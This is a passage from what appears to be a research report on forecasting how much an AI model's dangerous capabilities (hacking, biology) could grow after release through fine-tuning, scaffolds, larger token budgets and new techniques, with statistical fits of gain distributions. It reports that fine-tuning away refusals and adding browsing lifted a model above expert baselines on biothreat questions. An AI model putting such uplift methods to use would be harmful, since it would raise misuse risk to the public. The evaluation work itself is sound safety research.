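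In biology, the same effort produced substantial gains on many tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

This is the reverse of what the theory predicts, since biology, which relies on knowledge, gained more than hacking, which relies on action. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to ending the refusals and training the model to use a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the model had never refused the exercises and rarely found anything useful online. It had also already been trained extensively in general agent work. The size of the gain depended more on which obstacles OpenAI's post-training had left in place than on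 the domain.

The experiment supports the reply for hacking, but only for fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and contained no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and that their scaffolds were simple. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* points to a separate system, AgentFlow, in which an automated search for better scaffolds contributed a lot to what an open-weight model could do. The paper's own scaffold took months of work and specialist knowledge to build, which would stop a casual attacker but not a determined group.

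The company can adjust for the bias by matching the stage of development as well as the skill. If nobody has seriously tried to improve its model at hacking, the right precedent is the gain from the first serious attempts at programming, before developers had used up the easy improvements. If its testers have already fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks and built a good scaffold, the later, smaller programming gains are a better match. Gains in hacking may still differ from gains in programming, so the forecast needs a wider spread than the programming record alone would give.

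Eli and Joel recommend doing as much of the analysis as possible on benchmarks from the domain of concern. That requires developers to fine-tune their own models for harm and publish the scores before and after, as OpenAI did. Meta says in its report that a more comprehensive evaluation would include such tests and that it plans to add them.

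## Grouping by model generation and by how well the model was first tested

The company's ten past models come from several generations, and evaluators tested some better than others. Either difference could explain why one model later gained 2 points and another 30. If newer models have less unelicited capability, the company should give its older cases less weight. If large gains mostly follow poor first tests, it should group its cases by the quality of the first test, regardless of the model's age.

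### Two views of newer models

One view is that newer models have less unelicited capability, because developers now train them to plan, use tools and check their work, whereas earlier models needed scaffolds to make them do so. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fit this view. Guo and colleagues collected results in which GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one, although comparing only two scaffolds may understate the range.

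Small models seem to depend more on their scaffolds too. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six scaffolds in which one lightweight programming model's score varied by up to 44 points.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model that can carry out each step of a scaffold may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. If so, scaffolds will still add some capability to a model of that size, however well developers train it.

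The opposite view is that newer models have more unelicited capability, because a model must be capable enough to use extra tools and computing well. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviews every step before the first copy carries it out. On a chemistry benchmark, this scaffold beat an already optimised one by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but scored 12 points lower with a much weaker Qwen model. The Qwen reviewer replaced two thirds of the steps it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

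Sensitivity to the scaffold also doesn't always fall from one release to the next. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the choice among four scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.8's score by 23 points, its predecessor's by 19, and GLM-5.1's by less than 1. Both Claude models scored lowest in Codex, an OpenAI product that few evaluators would choose for a Claude model.

Which view is right may depend on the kind of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with a minimal scaffold and with a more elaborate one, a full programming product. When the task was to repair a known fault, the elaborate scaffold mainly helped the weaker models. The paper reports the same pattern on a public leaderboard, where one elaborate scaffold's lead over the minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. On more open-ended work, such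 as generating a whole program, only the stronger models could reliably use the elaborate scaffold's extra features.

### Three generations on the same large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made the most direct comparison of model generations. They found that larger token budgets raised scores on some benchmarks but hardly raised them on others. Their main experiment ran three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added existing data on two hacking benchmarks, for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks.

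The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt for expert questions to 100 million for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts per task under each of two conditions. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read in full, a summary replaced the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt.

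Without feedback, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. With feedback, it also showed the model whether the answer was right and ended the attempt at the first fully correct one. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, the gain was between 11 and 12 points either way.

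Feedback on whether an answer is correct helps a model keep looking after a wrong answer and stops it from abandoning a right one. A model used for hacking can get this feedback from the target system, and one used for programming can get it from automatic tests, but many users can't provide such a check.

Even the condition without feedback was lenient, since a model got credit if any one of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on the medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

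Comparing gains per tenfold increase in tokens is fairer because the usual budgets differ so much between benchmarks. These gains are about 12 points for FrontierMath, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose only from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, give or take 7.

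McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level once it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones generally kept improving. Curves can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably levelled off because the attack was too hard for it, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing much of it.

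Newer models tended to score higher at the largest budgets, except on HealthBench. The rate at which a model's score rises with extra tokens, once it has begun to solve tasks, is a better guide to headroom than the score itself, since a better model may score higher at every budget. On the hacking exercises, this rate rose with almost every release. Its rank correlation with release date was 0.94 across ten models, where 1 would mean that it rose with every release. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the correlation was 0.6, and six models in random order would reach at least that about 7% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, it was 0.2 or lower.

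Repeated attempts showed the reverse pattern. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten separate attempts that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but newer models tended to gain less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one. The company should therefore expect its new model to gain more from longer attempts at its hacking tasks than its older models did, and probably less from extra attempts.

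### Three scaffolds on five models

Starace tested whether stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Before collecting data, he registered the prediction that Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. He ran no earlier versions of these models, so the experiment compares strong models with weaker ones and provides little evidence about the effect of a model's age.

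The simplest scaffold was ReAct. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the last wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. With each scaffold, every model made three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark. These are the results in percentage points, leaving out the runs that a software fault spoiled:

| Model | Easier: best minus worst scaffold | Easier: best minus ReAct | Harder: best minus worst scaffold | Harder: best minus ReAct |
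|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 2 | 26 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank as the Claude models got stronger, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected the models differently, but not in the predicted direction.

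However, Haiku's 25-point gap on the easier questions came from the plan-first scaffold cutting its score from 46% to 23%. The best scaffold beat ReAct by only 2 points, so an evaluator who started with ReAct would have missed very little. When gains are measured over ReAct, even the results on the easier questions don't clearly support the prediction.

Starace offers two explanations for the results on the harder questions. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have had too little room to improve on the easier questions, where it already scored 83% with ReAct.

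The starting scores explain more of the difference in gains between the three strongest models. On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct, Gemini 69% and GPT-5.5 76%. With their best scaffolds, they scored within four points of each other (84%, 86% and 82%), so the models that started lower gained more.

The ranking of the gains is less certain than it looks in the table, because counting the spoiled runs as failures puts Opus below Gemini. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning because of its cost. A separate planning step may add less to a model that already plans as it reasons.

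Still, the choice of precedent could decide whether the company releases its model. Opus gained 1.4 logits and GPT-5.5 gained 0.36, although both are leading models and were tested on the same questions. Applying these gains to the company's score of 33% gives 67% and 41%, which are on opposite sides of the 60% limit.

### How the starting scaffold changes the gain

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the starting scaffold. They had AI models rewrite the scaffold of another model, whose weights stayed the same, and scored the result on tasks that the rewriting model had never seen. On two benchmarks, GAIA and Terminal-Bench, they repeated this from three starting scaffolds. One was an empty stub that solved nothing, and another was OpenCode, an existing programming agent. The third was a working research agent for GAIA and a simple command-line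 loop for Terminal-Bench.

They reported the *normalised gain*, the share of the remaining room that the new scaffold captured:

g = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before).

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Score before | Mean normalised gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Empty stub | 0% | 0.310 | 31 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 | 0.9 |
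| Terminal-Bench | Empty stub | 0% | 0.309 | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 1.2 |

The normalised gain is divided by the remaining room for improvement, so it already allows for a low score having further to rise. Even so, the normalised gain on GAIA was about 13 times larger when measured from the stub than from the research agent. The raw gain in percentage points was over 30 times larger.

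None of these gains measures the full headroom. On GAIA, the rewritten stubs averaged 31%, while the research agent scored 60% before anyone improved it. The headroom above the stub was therefore at least 60 points, about twice the recorded gain. Similarly, the rewriting models gained only 0.9 points over the research agent within their budget for test runs, and larger gains may still be possible.

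When the starting scaffold is decent, a model's generation may hardly affect how much it gains from a better one. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 284 programming tasks, first with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line and then with each developer's own product. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 31.8% to 34.9% and its successor from 38.9% to 41.9%, a gain of about 3 points each. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.5 points and GPT-5.4 gained 5.5. Every score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so only GPT-5.4's gain is distinguishable from chance.

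How thoroughly a model was first tested also depends on how many attempts it was allowed. Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Elicitation or Expansion?*, 2026) optimised a scaffold for a small OpenAI model that had to predict the charges in legal cases. With one attempt per case, the success rate rose by 25 points. With 64 attempts, where one right answer was enough, it rose by only 3. The new scaffold had mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve some of the time. An evaluator who had allowed 64 attempts from the start would therefore have seen little improvement from the new scaffold.

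More attempts can't replace every improvement, though. One of Kim and colleagues' test questions was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the article the model needed. The optimised scaffold instead searched for a name found in the first search. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

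### Matching the quality of the first test

The company can count a past model's gain as comparable only if evaluators first elicited that model about as well as the company has elicited its new one. The scaffold, tools and feedback should be about as good, and the token budget and number of attempts about as large.

A simple way to check a scaffold is to see whether a freely available one beats it. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, Ursekar and colleagues' starting scaffold scored 34%. The model that was best at rewriting the scaffold raised this to about 78%, a gain of 44 points, but the best of five existing scaffolds scored 73% without any changes. For a company that had already tested its model with that existing scaffold, the relevant precedent is a gain of about 5 points.

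The rule can greatly change the company's forecast. Suppose the company finds that the two models with the largest gains, of 20 and 30 points, had tools in their first tests but token budgets that were too small even by the standards of the time. It tested its new model with a generous budget, so it drops both. With the bell curve from the original example, the 95th percentile of the gain falls from 24 points to 12, and the resulting score falls from 57% to 45%.

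### A careful test before a new technique

The rule is harder to apply when the first test was careful and someone later invented a new kind of technique. Suppose evaluators tested the 30-point model as well as anyone could in early 2024, and the gain came from training it to reason at length, a method they could not have used. By today's standards, the first test was incomplete. The company's new model already has that training, so a literal reading of the rule would exclude the case.

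The same reading would exclude every model that gained from a new technique, because its first test lacked that technique. The company would then be forecasting as if nobody will invent another useful technique. It should therefore judge each test by the methods available when the evaluators ran it, which makes a careful test from 2024 comparable to a careful test from 2026. The 30 points are evidence of how much an unforeseen technique can add, though the company shouldn't expect reasoning to produce the same gain again.

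If the company keeps the 30-point case and drops only the 20-point one, the 95th percentile rises back to 23 points, so a judgement about a single old test nearly doubles its forecast.

Such judgements need a date, because standards change fast. McFadyen and colleagues report that Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 tokens per FrontierMath problem in early 2025 to 1 million by November. Evaluators who used the smaller budget in March 2025 were following normal practice, but using it a year later would have been careless.

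A new technique may add little to a well-tested model. The reviewing scaffold in *Harness-Zero* added only 1 to 4 points for the two strong models, and most of Zhang and colleagues' capability boundaries held when developers released new versions of old base models. But when Ursekar and colleagues gave the same scaffolds to successive Claude and GPT models released between November 2025 and July 2026, newer releases generally improved the scaffolds more. People who work on the company's model after release may therefore have better AI help than its testers had, even if nobody invents a new kind of technique.

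The rule's main weakness is that someone has to judge how good each test was. A manager who wants to release the model can call every test that preceded a large gain careless, and a critic can call the same tests careful. To limit this, the company can ask someone who hasn't seen the later scores to grade the tests from the original reports. This won't work when a report leaves out the test settings, as many do.

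The company can also reduce how much it has to forecast by first running its new model with the best scaffold, tools and budget known today. If this raises the score from 33% to 38%, it no longer has to predict those five points. It then only has to forecast what better tuning or techniques that don't exist yet might add to the 38%, based on past models whose evaluators took the same care. Most of those models' later gains will probably be small, with a few large ones where a new technique appeared shortly after testing.

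## Which distribution fits

Once the company has chosen its past cases, it has to turn them into a probability. Its ten models gained 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 points, and the new one would cross the 60% limit with a gain of more than 27. The chance of that is 3% if the company fits a bell curve to the ten gains, 6% with a lognormal curve, and 13% with a power law starting at 2 points. The company accepts a risk of up to 5%, so it can release the model only if it trusts the bell curve estimate.

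Only one of the ten gains exceeded 27 points, so the answer depends mostly on the *tail* of the curve, the part beyond nearly all the data. With so few cases there, the best basis for choosing a tail is an idea of the process that produces the gains.

### Four shapes and the processes behind them

A gain G has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the bell curve. If ln G has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

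P(G > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The median is e^μ, and the 95th percentile is e^(μ + 1.645σ).

Lognormal gains arise when many independent factors multiply. Suppose a year brings twelve small improvements, and each is equally likely to have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.1 or 1.4. Six of each multiply to about 13. Twelve gains of 1.4 would multiply to about 57, but the chance of that is 1 in 4,096. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* explains that the logarithm of such a product is a sum of independent terms, and that sums of many independent terms approach a normal distribution.

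Enhancements may not be independent, though. Gundlach and colleagues tested several training improvements one at a time and then combined them. The combination was 7.9 times as efficient as the starting point, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Such overlap makes very large totals rarer. Eli and Joel found no overlap between two scaffolds, ReAct and LATS, on a question-answering benchmark. They estimated the CEG at about 4 for ReAct, about 400 for LATS, and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product. All three figures depend on a line through two data points.

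The second shape is the *power law*, also called the Pareto distribution:

P(G > x) = (m/x)^a for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest gain that the law covers, and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, doubling x halves the chance that a gain exceeds x, however large x is. Under a lognormal curve, each further doubling cuts that chance by a bigger factor than the last. A power law therefore suits a world in which most enhancements add little and the total depends largely on whether one of the rare huge ones turned up.

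A power law can also arise without breakthroughs. Repeated random multiplication produces a lognormal distribution, but Mitzenmacher shows that if each case stops growing at a random time, and those times are exponentially distributed, the sizes have a power-law tail. Something similar could happen with AI models, because people keep working on some of them for years and drop others within weeks. A record that included both kinds could have a power-law tail even if gains over any fixed period were lognormal, so the company should compare gains over equal periods.

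Mitzenmacher also warns against inferring a cause from the shape of a curve. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived the power law in word frequencies from the efficiency of language, but the psychologist Miller then pointed out that typing at random would also produce a power law.

A *bounded* distribution has a largest possible value M. A common choice is the beta distribution, in which the density of u = G/M is proportional to

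u^(p−1) (1 − u)^(q−1) for u between 0 and 1,

where p and q set the shape. It fits the idea that a base model has a ceiling. Suppose better elicitation could fix at most 40 points' worth of a model's failures, and each new enhancement fixes half of what remains. The gains are then 20, 10, 5 and so on, and the total never passes 40 however many enhancements people invent. In percentage points there is always a bound, because no score can exceed 100%.

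The last shape is a *mixture*, in which a share π of cases gain nothing and the rest follow some other curve:

P(G > x) = (1 − π) S(x) for x > 0,

where S(x) is the chance that a case with a real gain exceeds x. This makes sense if an enhancement has to match the task before it can help at all. InstructGPT's training, for instance, did a great deal for following instructions and nothing on many other language tests.

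### What studies of improvement sizes have found

Nobody has published a large record of how much unchanged AI models gained after release. The nearest substitutes measure other kinds of improvement.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements to the best known scores on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each one in logits and modelled the size of the t-th improvement on a benchmark as

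ln(size) = α + β ln t + ε,

where ε follows the bell curve. The sizes are therefore lognormal around a typical value that shrinks as records accumulate. Their fitted numbers imply a typical first improvement of about 0.21 logits and a typical tenth of about 0.06. One improvement in twenty would be about six times the typical size. The power law in their title is the rate at which improvements shrink, which is a different matter from how much they vary.

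They assumed the lognormal spread and did not test it against a heavier tail. Their data also include only new records, not failed attempts, and a record could come from a new model or from better use of an old one. They concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes the same view of large, broad improvements in AI algorithms and calls the evidence highly limited.

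Other studies find gains concentrated in a few steps. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold rise in training efficiency up to 2023. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed about 2.6. Most of the changes they tested individually gave less than a factor of 2, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. However, the large factors are extrapolations to more compute than they used. All of these are also changes to training.

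*Program Distillation* (2026) examines runs in which AI models repeatedly tried to improve a policy (a rule for choosing actions). In the 244 runs that made any progress, the first improvement supplied an average of 68.7% of the total gain, and the first three supplied 87.6%. Changes to a policy's structure yielded at least a quarter of the total gain in 12.8% of attempts, compared with 2.3% for changes to its numerical parameters. These results are consistent with progress coming mostly from a few breakthroughs, but the average is raised by runs with only one improvement, where the first improvement supplies 100% of the gain by definition. Early gains may also be larger because the easiest improvements come first.

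The best measurement of a tail comes from outside AI research. Large internet companies test thousands of small product changes on randomly chosen users. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews such data from Facebook, eBay and Microsoft's search engine Bing, and all three show heavy tails. At Bing, the best-fitting curve had a tail exponent of about 1.3, and a few outlying changes produced a large share of the total improvement, even though Bing was a mature product.

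They also show that the assumed tail changes how much to trust a surprising result. If the true effects at Bing followed a bell curve with the same overall spread, a typical experiment's estimate should shrink to roughly 40% of its measured size, whether large or small. Under the heavy-tailed curve, small estimates should shrink almost to zero and very large ones hardly at all, because a huge result is more likely to be real than lucky. Partial pooling with bell curves, as in the company's scaffold example, could therefore shrink a real breakthrough too much. Search engine changes are a distant analogy for AI enhancements, but they show that a long process of small refinements can produce heavy-tailed effects.

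### A fit to thirteen gains

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues is closer to the company's problem because it covers enhancements to existing models. Its CEGs for thirteen single enhancements are 20, 13, 43, 26, 9, 10, 26, 8, 6, 5, 10, 22 and 130. Nine of these are lower bounds, but treating them all as exact is the easiest way to start.

The lognormal fit takes five steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each gain. The logarithms run from 1.61 (for 5) to 4.87 (for 130) and add up to 36.08.
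2. Divide by 13 to get μ = 2.775. The median gain is e^2.775, or about 16.
3. Subtract μ from each logarithm and square the results, which add up to 9.60. Then σ = √(9.60/12), or 0.894.
4. The 95th percentile is e^(2.775 + 1.645 × 0.894), or about 70.
5. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, which is (4.605 − 2.775)/0.894, or 2.05, standard deviations above the mean. The chance of a gain above 100 is therefore about 2%.

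For the power law, start at the smallest gain, so m = 5. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend the method of maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. That exponent is

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m).

The sum is 36.08 − 13 × 1.609, or 15.16, so a = 13/15.16, or about 0.86. One gain in twenty exceeds 5 × 20^(1/0.86), or about 160. The chance of a gain above 100 is (5/100)^0.86, or about 8%.

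The table also includes a bounded distribution and a mixture. The bounded one is a beta distribution for the gain in orders of magnitude, with a ceiling of four (a CEG of 10,000) and the same mean and spread as the data. The mixture assumes that 40% of enhancements (an invented figure) do nothing on the task in question and that the rest follow the lognormal.

| Shape | Median | Exceeded by 1 in 20 | Exceeded by 1 in 100 | Chance of more than 100 |
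|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 16 | 70 | 130 | 2% |
| Power law from 5 | 11 | 160 | 1,070 | 8% |
| Bounded at 10,000 | 15 | 76 | 150 | 3% |
| Mixture, 40% with no gain | 7 | 55 | 110 | 1% |

The power law and the lognormal differ by a factor of about 2 at the 1-in-20 level and about 8 at the 1-in-100 level. For a gain above 1,000, the chance is about 1% under the power law and 2 in a million under the lognormal.

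An exponent below 1 also means that the power law has no finite mean. In a sample of 13 gains from this curve, the largest would typically be around 100. In a sample of 130 it would be around 1,500. The largest gain grows faster than the number of cases, so the average keeps rising as the record gets longer and never settles. That doesn't affect a rule about the 95th percentile, but it makes any calculation of average harm impossible unless something limits the tail. (Clauset and colleagues write the exponent as a + 1, or 1.86 here. Values between 2 and 3 are typical of the power laws that people find in practice, so this tail is unusually heavy.)

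The mixture more than halves the median but lowers the 95th percentile only from 70 to 55. Without a mixture, finding more enhancements that failed can raise the upper end of the forecast when it should lower it. Suppose the company finds five more cases in which an enhancement had no effect (a CEG of 1) and fits a single lognormal to all eighteen cases. The median falls to 7, but the spread widens so much that the 95th percentile rises from 70 to 85. A mixture fitted to the same cases lowers the 95th percentile to 60. A forecaster who finds many near-zero gains should therefore model them separately.

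### Changing a few of the numbers

The lognormal fit depends heavily on a few of the thirteen numbers. For data cleaning, the fit uses the survey's CEG of 5, but the survey also gives a CEG of more than 2,000 on harder mathematics, where the model also submitted its most common answer. For InstructGPT, the fit uses 130, but the survey also gives more than 3,900 for following instructions. Eli and Joel estimated the gain on an average task for twelve of the thirteen enhancements, and nine of their figures are lower than the survey's.

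| Data used for the lognormal | Median | Exceeded by 1 in 20 | Chance of more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen gains as above | 16 | 70 | 2% |
| The same without InstructGPT | 13 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Eli and Joel's figures for an average task | 8 | 36 | 0.3% |
| 5 and 130 replaced by 2,000 and 3,900 | 33 | 970 | 29% |

Replacing two of the thirteen numbers multiplies the 95th percentile by 14, a much bigger change than switching from a lognormal to a power law. With those replacements, a power law starting at 6 has a 95th percentile of about 1,000, almost the same as the lognormal's. Part of the 2,000 comes from voting among answers rather than only from data cleaning. Using 67, the bound for cleaned data alone, still gives a 95th percentile of about 390.

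The right row depends on the question. If the company is worried about one specific task, it needs the gains on similar tasks rather than an average or a best case. If it is worried about the worst outcome over many dangerous tasks, the best figures are more relevant. Even then, a flat baseline may have inflated the 2,000, and InstructGPT's training optimised the score that the 3,900 is based on.

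### Lower bounds

Nine of the thirteen gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues could compare each enhanced model only with the larger plain models that existed. If a plain model with 100 times the small model's compute had also performed worse than the small model with the verifier, the verifier's bound would have been 100 instead of 26.

Statisticians call such data *censored*. For example, if a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, we know only that they survived at least until the trial ended. Treating a bound as an exact value pulls the curve down. Discarding the bounds would be worse here, because it would leave only the four exact values, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

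A likelihood can use both kinds of data. An exact gain x contributes the density f(x), the height of the curve at that value. A bound c contributes S(c), the whole probability that the gain exceeds c. The likelihood of the record is the product

L = Π f(xᵢ) × Π S(cⱼ),

with the first product over the exact gains and the second over the bounds. The fit then picks the curve that makes L largest. Entering InstructGPT's 130 as a bound no longer requires the curve to be high near 130, only that it leave enough probability above it.

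For the power law, this changes only the numerator of the formula for a, which now counts only the exact gains. The sum of logarithms still covers all thirteen cases, so a = 4/15.16, or about 0.26. The median rises to 69 and the 95th percentile to more than 400,000. The lognormal has no such formula, so a computer has to search for the best μ and σ. The best values are about 4.10 and 1.84, which give a median of about 60, a 95th percentile of about 1,250 and a 39% chance of a gain above 100.

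These results are much too high because the calculation ignores evidence that puts an upper limit on the gains. On a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than a 9-fold increase in size, to 540 billion parameters, did. If prompting had also improved the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion did, Davidson and colleagues' rule of keeping the highest figure would have given 67. The gain on that benchmark was therefore probably between 9 and 67, at least if it was similar for both sizes, so its contribution to L should be S(9) − S(67) rather than the probability of any gain above 9.

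The bounds are also soft, as Eli and Joel note, because researchers choose tests that favour their methods. The second estimate for step-by-step prompting was well below the original bound of 9. Each bound holds only for its own benchmark and family of models.

It is more moderate, and gives a more believable answer, to assume that each true gain was twice its bound. The lognormal's median would then be 26 and its 95th percentile about 170. The factor of two is a guess, but it shows that even mild censoring matters as much as the choice between a lognormal and a power law. Instead of guessing, researchers could put an upper limit on many of these gains by recording the smallest comparison that failed alongside the largest that succeeded.

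### Why thirteen gains can't settle the shape

Thirteen numbers are too few to tell which curve is right, even if all of them were exact. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on the logarithmic plot that people often use to spot power laws. With samples of that size, their statistical test usually failed to reject the power law for any of the three. They suggest having at least 50 values before trusting even the exponent.

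The two main candidates are the power law and the lognormal, and which one fits the survey data better depends on where the lognormal starts. The power law makes the thirteen gains about 4 times as probable as the lognormal does, but it has an unfair advantage because it starts at the smallest observed gain, 5, and puts no probability on smaller gains. If the lognormal also has to start at 5, it makes the gains about twice as probable as the power law does. An advantage that small means little, because the lognormal has one more adjustable number.

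The exponent is just as uncertain. Its standard error is a/√n, or 0.24. Moving the exponent one standard error down or up gives 0.62 or 1.10, with 95th percentiles of about 630 and 77. The estimates also depend on where the power law starts. If it covers only the nine gains of 10 or more, the exponent becomes 1.17, the mean is finite, and the 95th percentile for all thirteen gains drops to 94. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values in the tail to locate the starting point well in their tests, so with thirteen gains the choice between 5 and 10 is arbitrary.

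Thirteen cases also provide very little information about the 95th percentile. The chance that none of them exceeds the true 95th percentile is 0.95^13, or 51%, so about half of all records this short would contain no example of the gains a safety buffer is supposed to cover.

Clauset and colleagues argue that when two curves fit equally well, the choice between them still matters for predicting large and rare events, because curves that look the same within the data can differ enormously beyond it.

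### Long tail or ceiling?

The data aren't enough to determine which tail fits, so the choice depends on arguments about what enhancements can do. Eli and Joel argue both sides.

They suggest that the gains may have a long right tail because language models may inherently lack some abilities, such as mathematics or long-range planning, that enhancements can supply. Existing abilities, such as translation or summarising, may improve only a little. If so, enhancements will improve performance on a few tasks far more than on the rest, and more training compute would be a very poor substitute for the enhancement.

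Some of that tail may come from the unit, however. Log₁₀ CEG is the gain in logits divided by b, the number of logits that a tenfold increase in training compute adds. Suppose every enhancement adds exactly 0.4 logits, and b is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The CEG exceeds 10,000 whenever b is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time, and exceeds 100 million 5% of the time. This tail is heavier than any power law, even though every enhancement is equally good. A forecaster who sees a long tail in CEGs should check whether the gains in logits also have one before widening a safety buffer because of it. The company's limit is a test score, so its buffer should depend on the tail in logits.

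Eli and Joel think it practically impossible that any enhancements could make GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, GPT-2's total gain on that task has a ceiling below four orders of magnitude, or a CEG of 10,000. They offer this as an aid to intuition, and it is convincing, because a small model trained on ordinary web text can't have stored everything the task needs. But it only establishes that ceiling for one old model on one hard task. The ceiling could be very different for an easier task or a more capable model.

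The two arguments are compatible if the tail is long up to a point and then stops. A *truncated* distribution keeps the shape of the original curve up to a maximum M and removes everything above it:

P(G > x) = (S(x) − S(M)) / (1 − S(M)) for x up to M.

Dividing by 1 − S(M) spreads the removed probability over the gains that remain possible. Clauset and colleagues also describe a softer version, a power law multiplied by e^(−λx), in which very large gains become rapidly less likely but nothing forbids them. Refitting the truncated power law to the thirteen gains, with different ceilings, gives:

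| Largest possible CEG | Mean | Exceeded by 1 in 20 | Exceeded by 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | infinite | 160 | 1,070 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 160 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 150 | 520 |
| 200 | 27 | 110 | 170 |

Any ceiling makes the mean finite, so average harm can be calculated again, though the result depends on where the ceiling is. A ceiling of 10,000 leaves the 1-in-20 figure unchanged, and even one of 1,000 barely lowers it. The GPT-2 argument is therefore correct but makes almost no difference to a company with a 5% limit. It would matter much more to a regulator who wanted to rule out all but one case in a thousand.

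A ceiling matters more when the company works in percentage points, because the scale runs only from 0 to 100. Without a ceiling, the power law fitted to its ten gains has a 95th percentile of 96 points, which would take the new model from 33% to an impossible 129%. Truncating the curve at 67 points, the most the model could gain, lowers the 95th percentile to 45 points and the resulting score to 78%. The chance of crossing the 60% limit stays at about 13%.

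That chance is 3% under the bell curve, 6% under the lognormal and 13% under the truncated power law. The bell curve is the hardest to defend because it gives one model in eight a negative gain, even though users can always go back to the old set-up if a new one is worse. Nothing in the record rules out either of the others, so the company could reasonably average the three estimates. Weighting them equally gives 7%. To get below 5%, the company would have to put about two thirds of the weight on the bell curve.

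## How gains build up in the months after release

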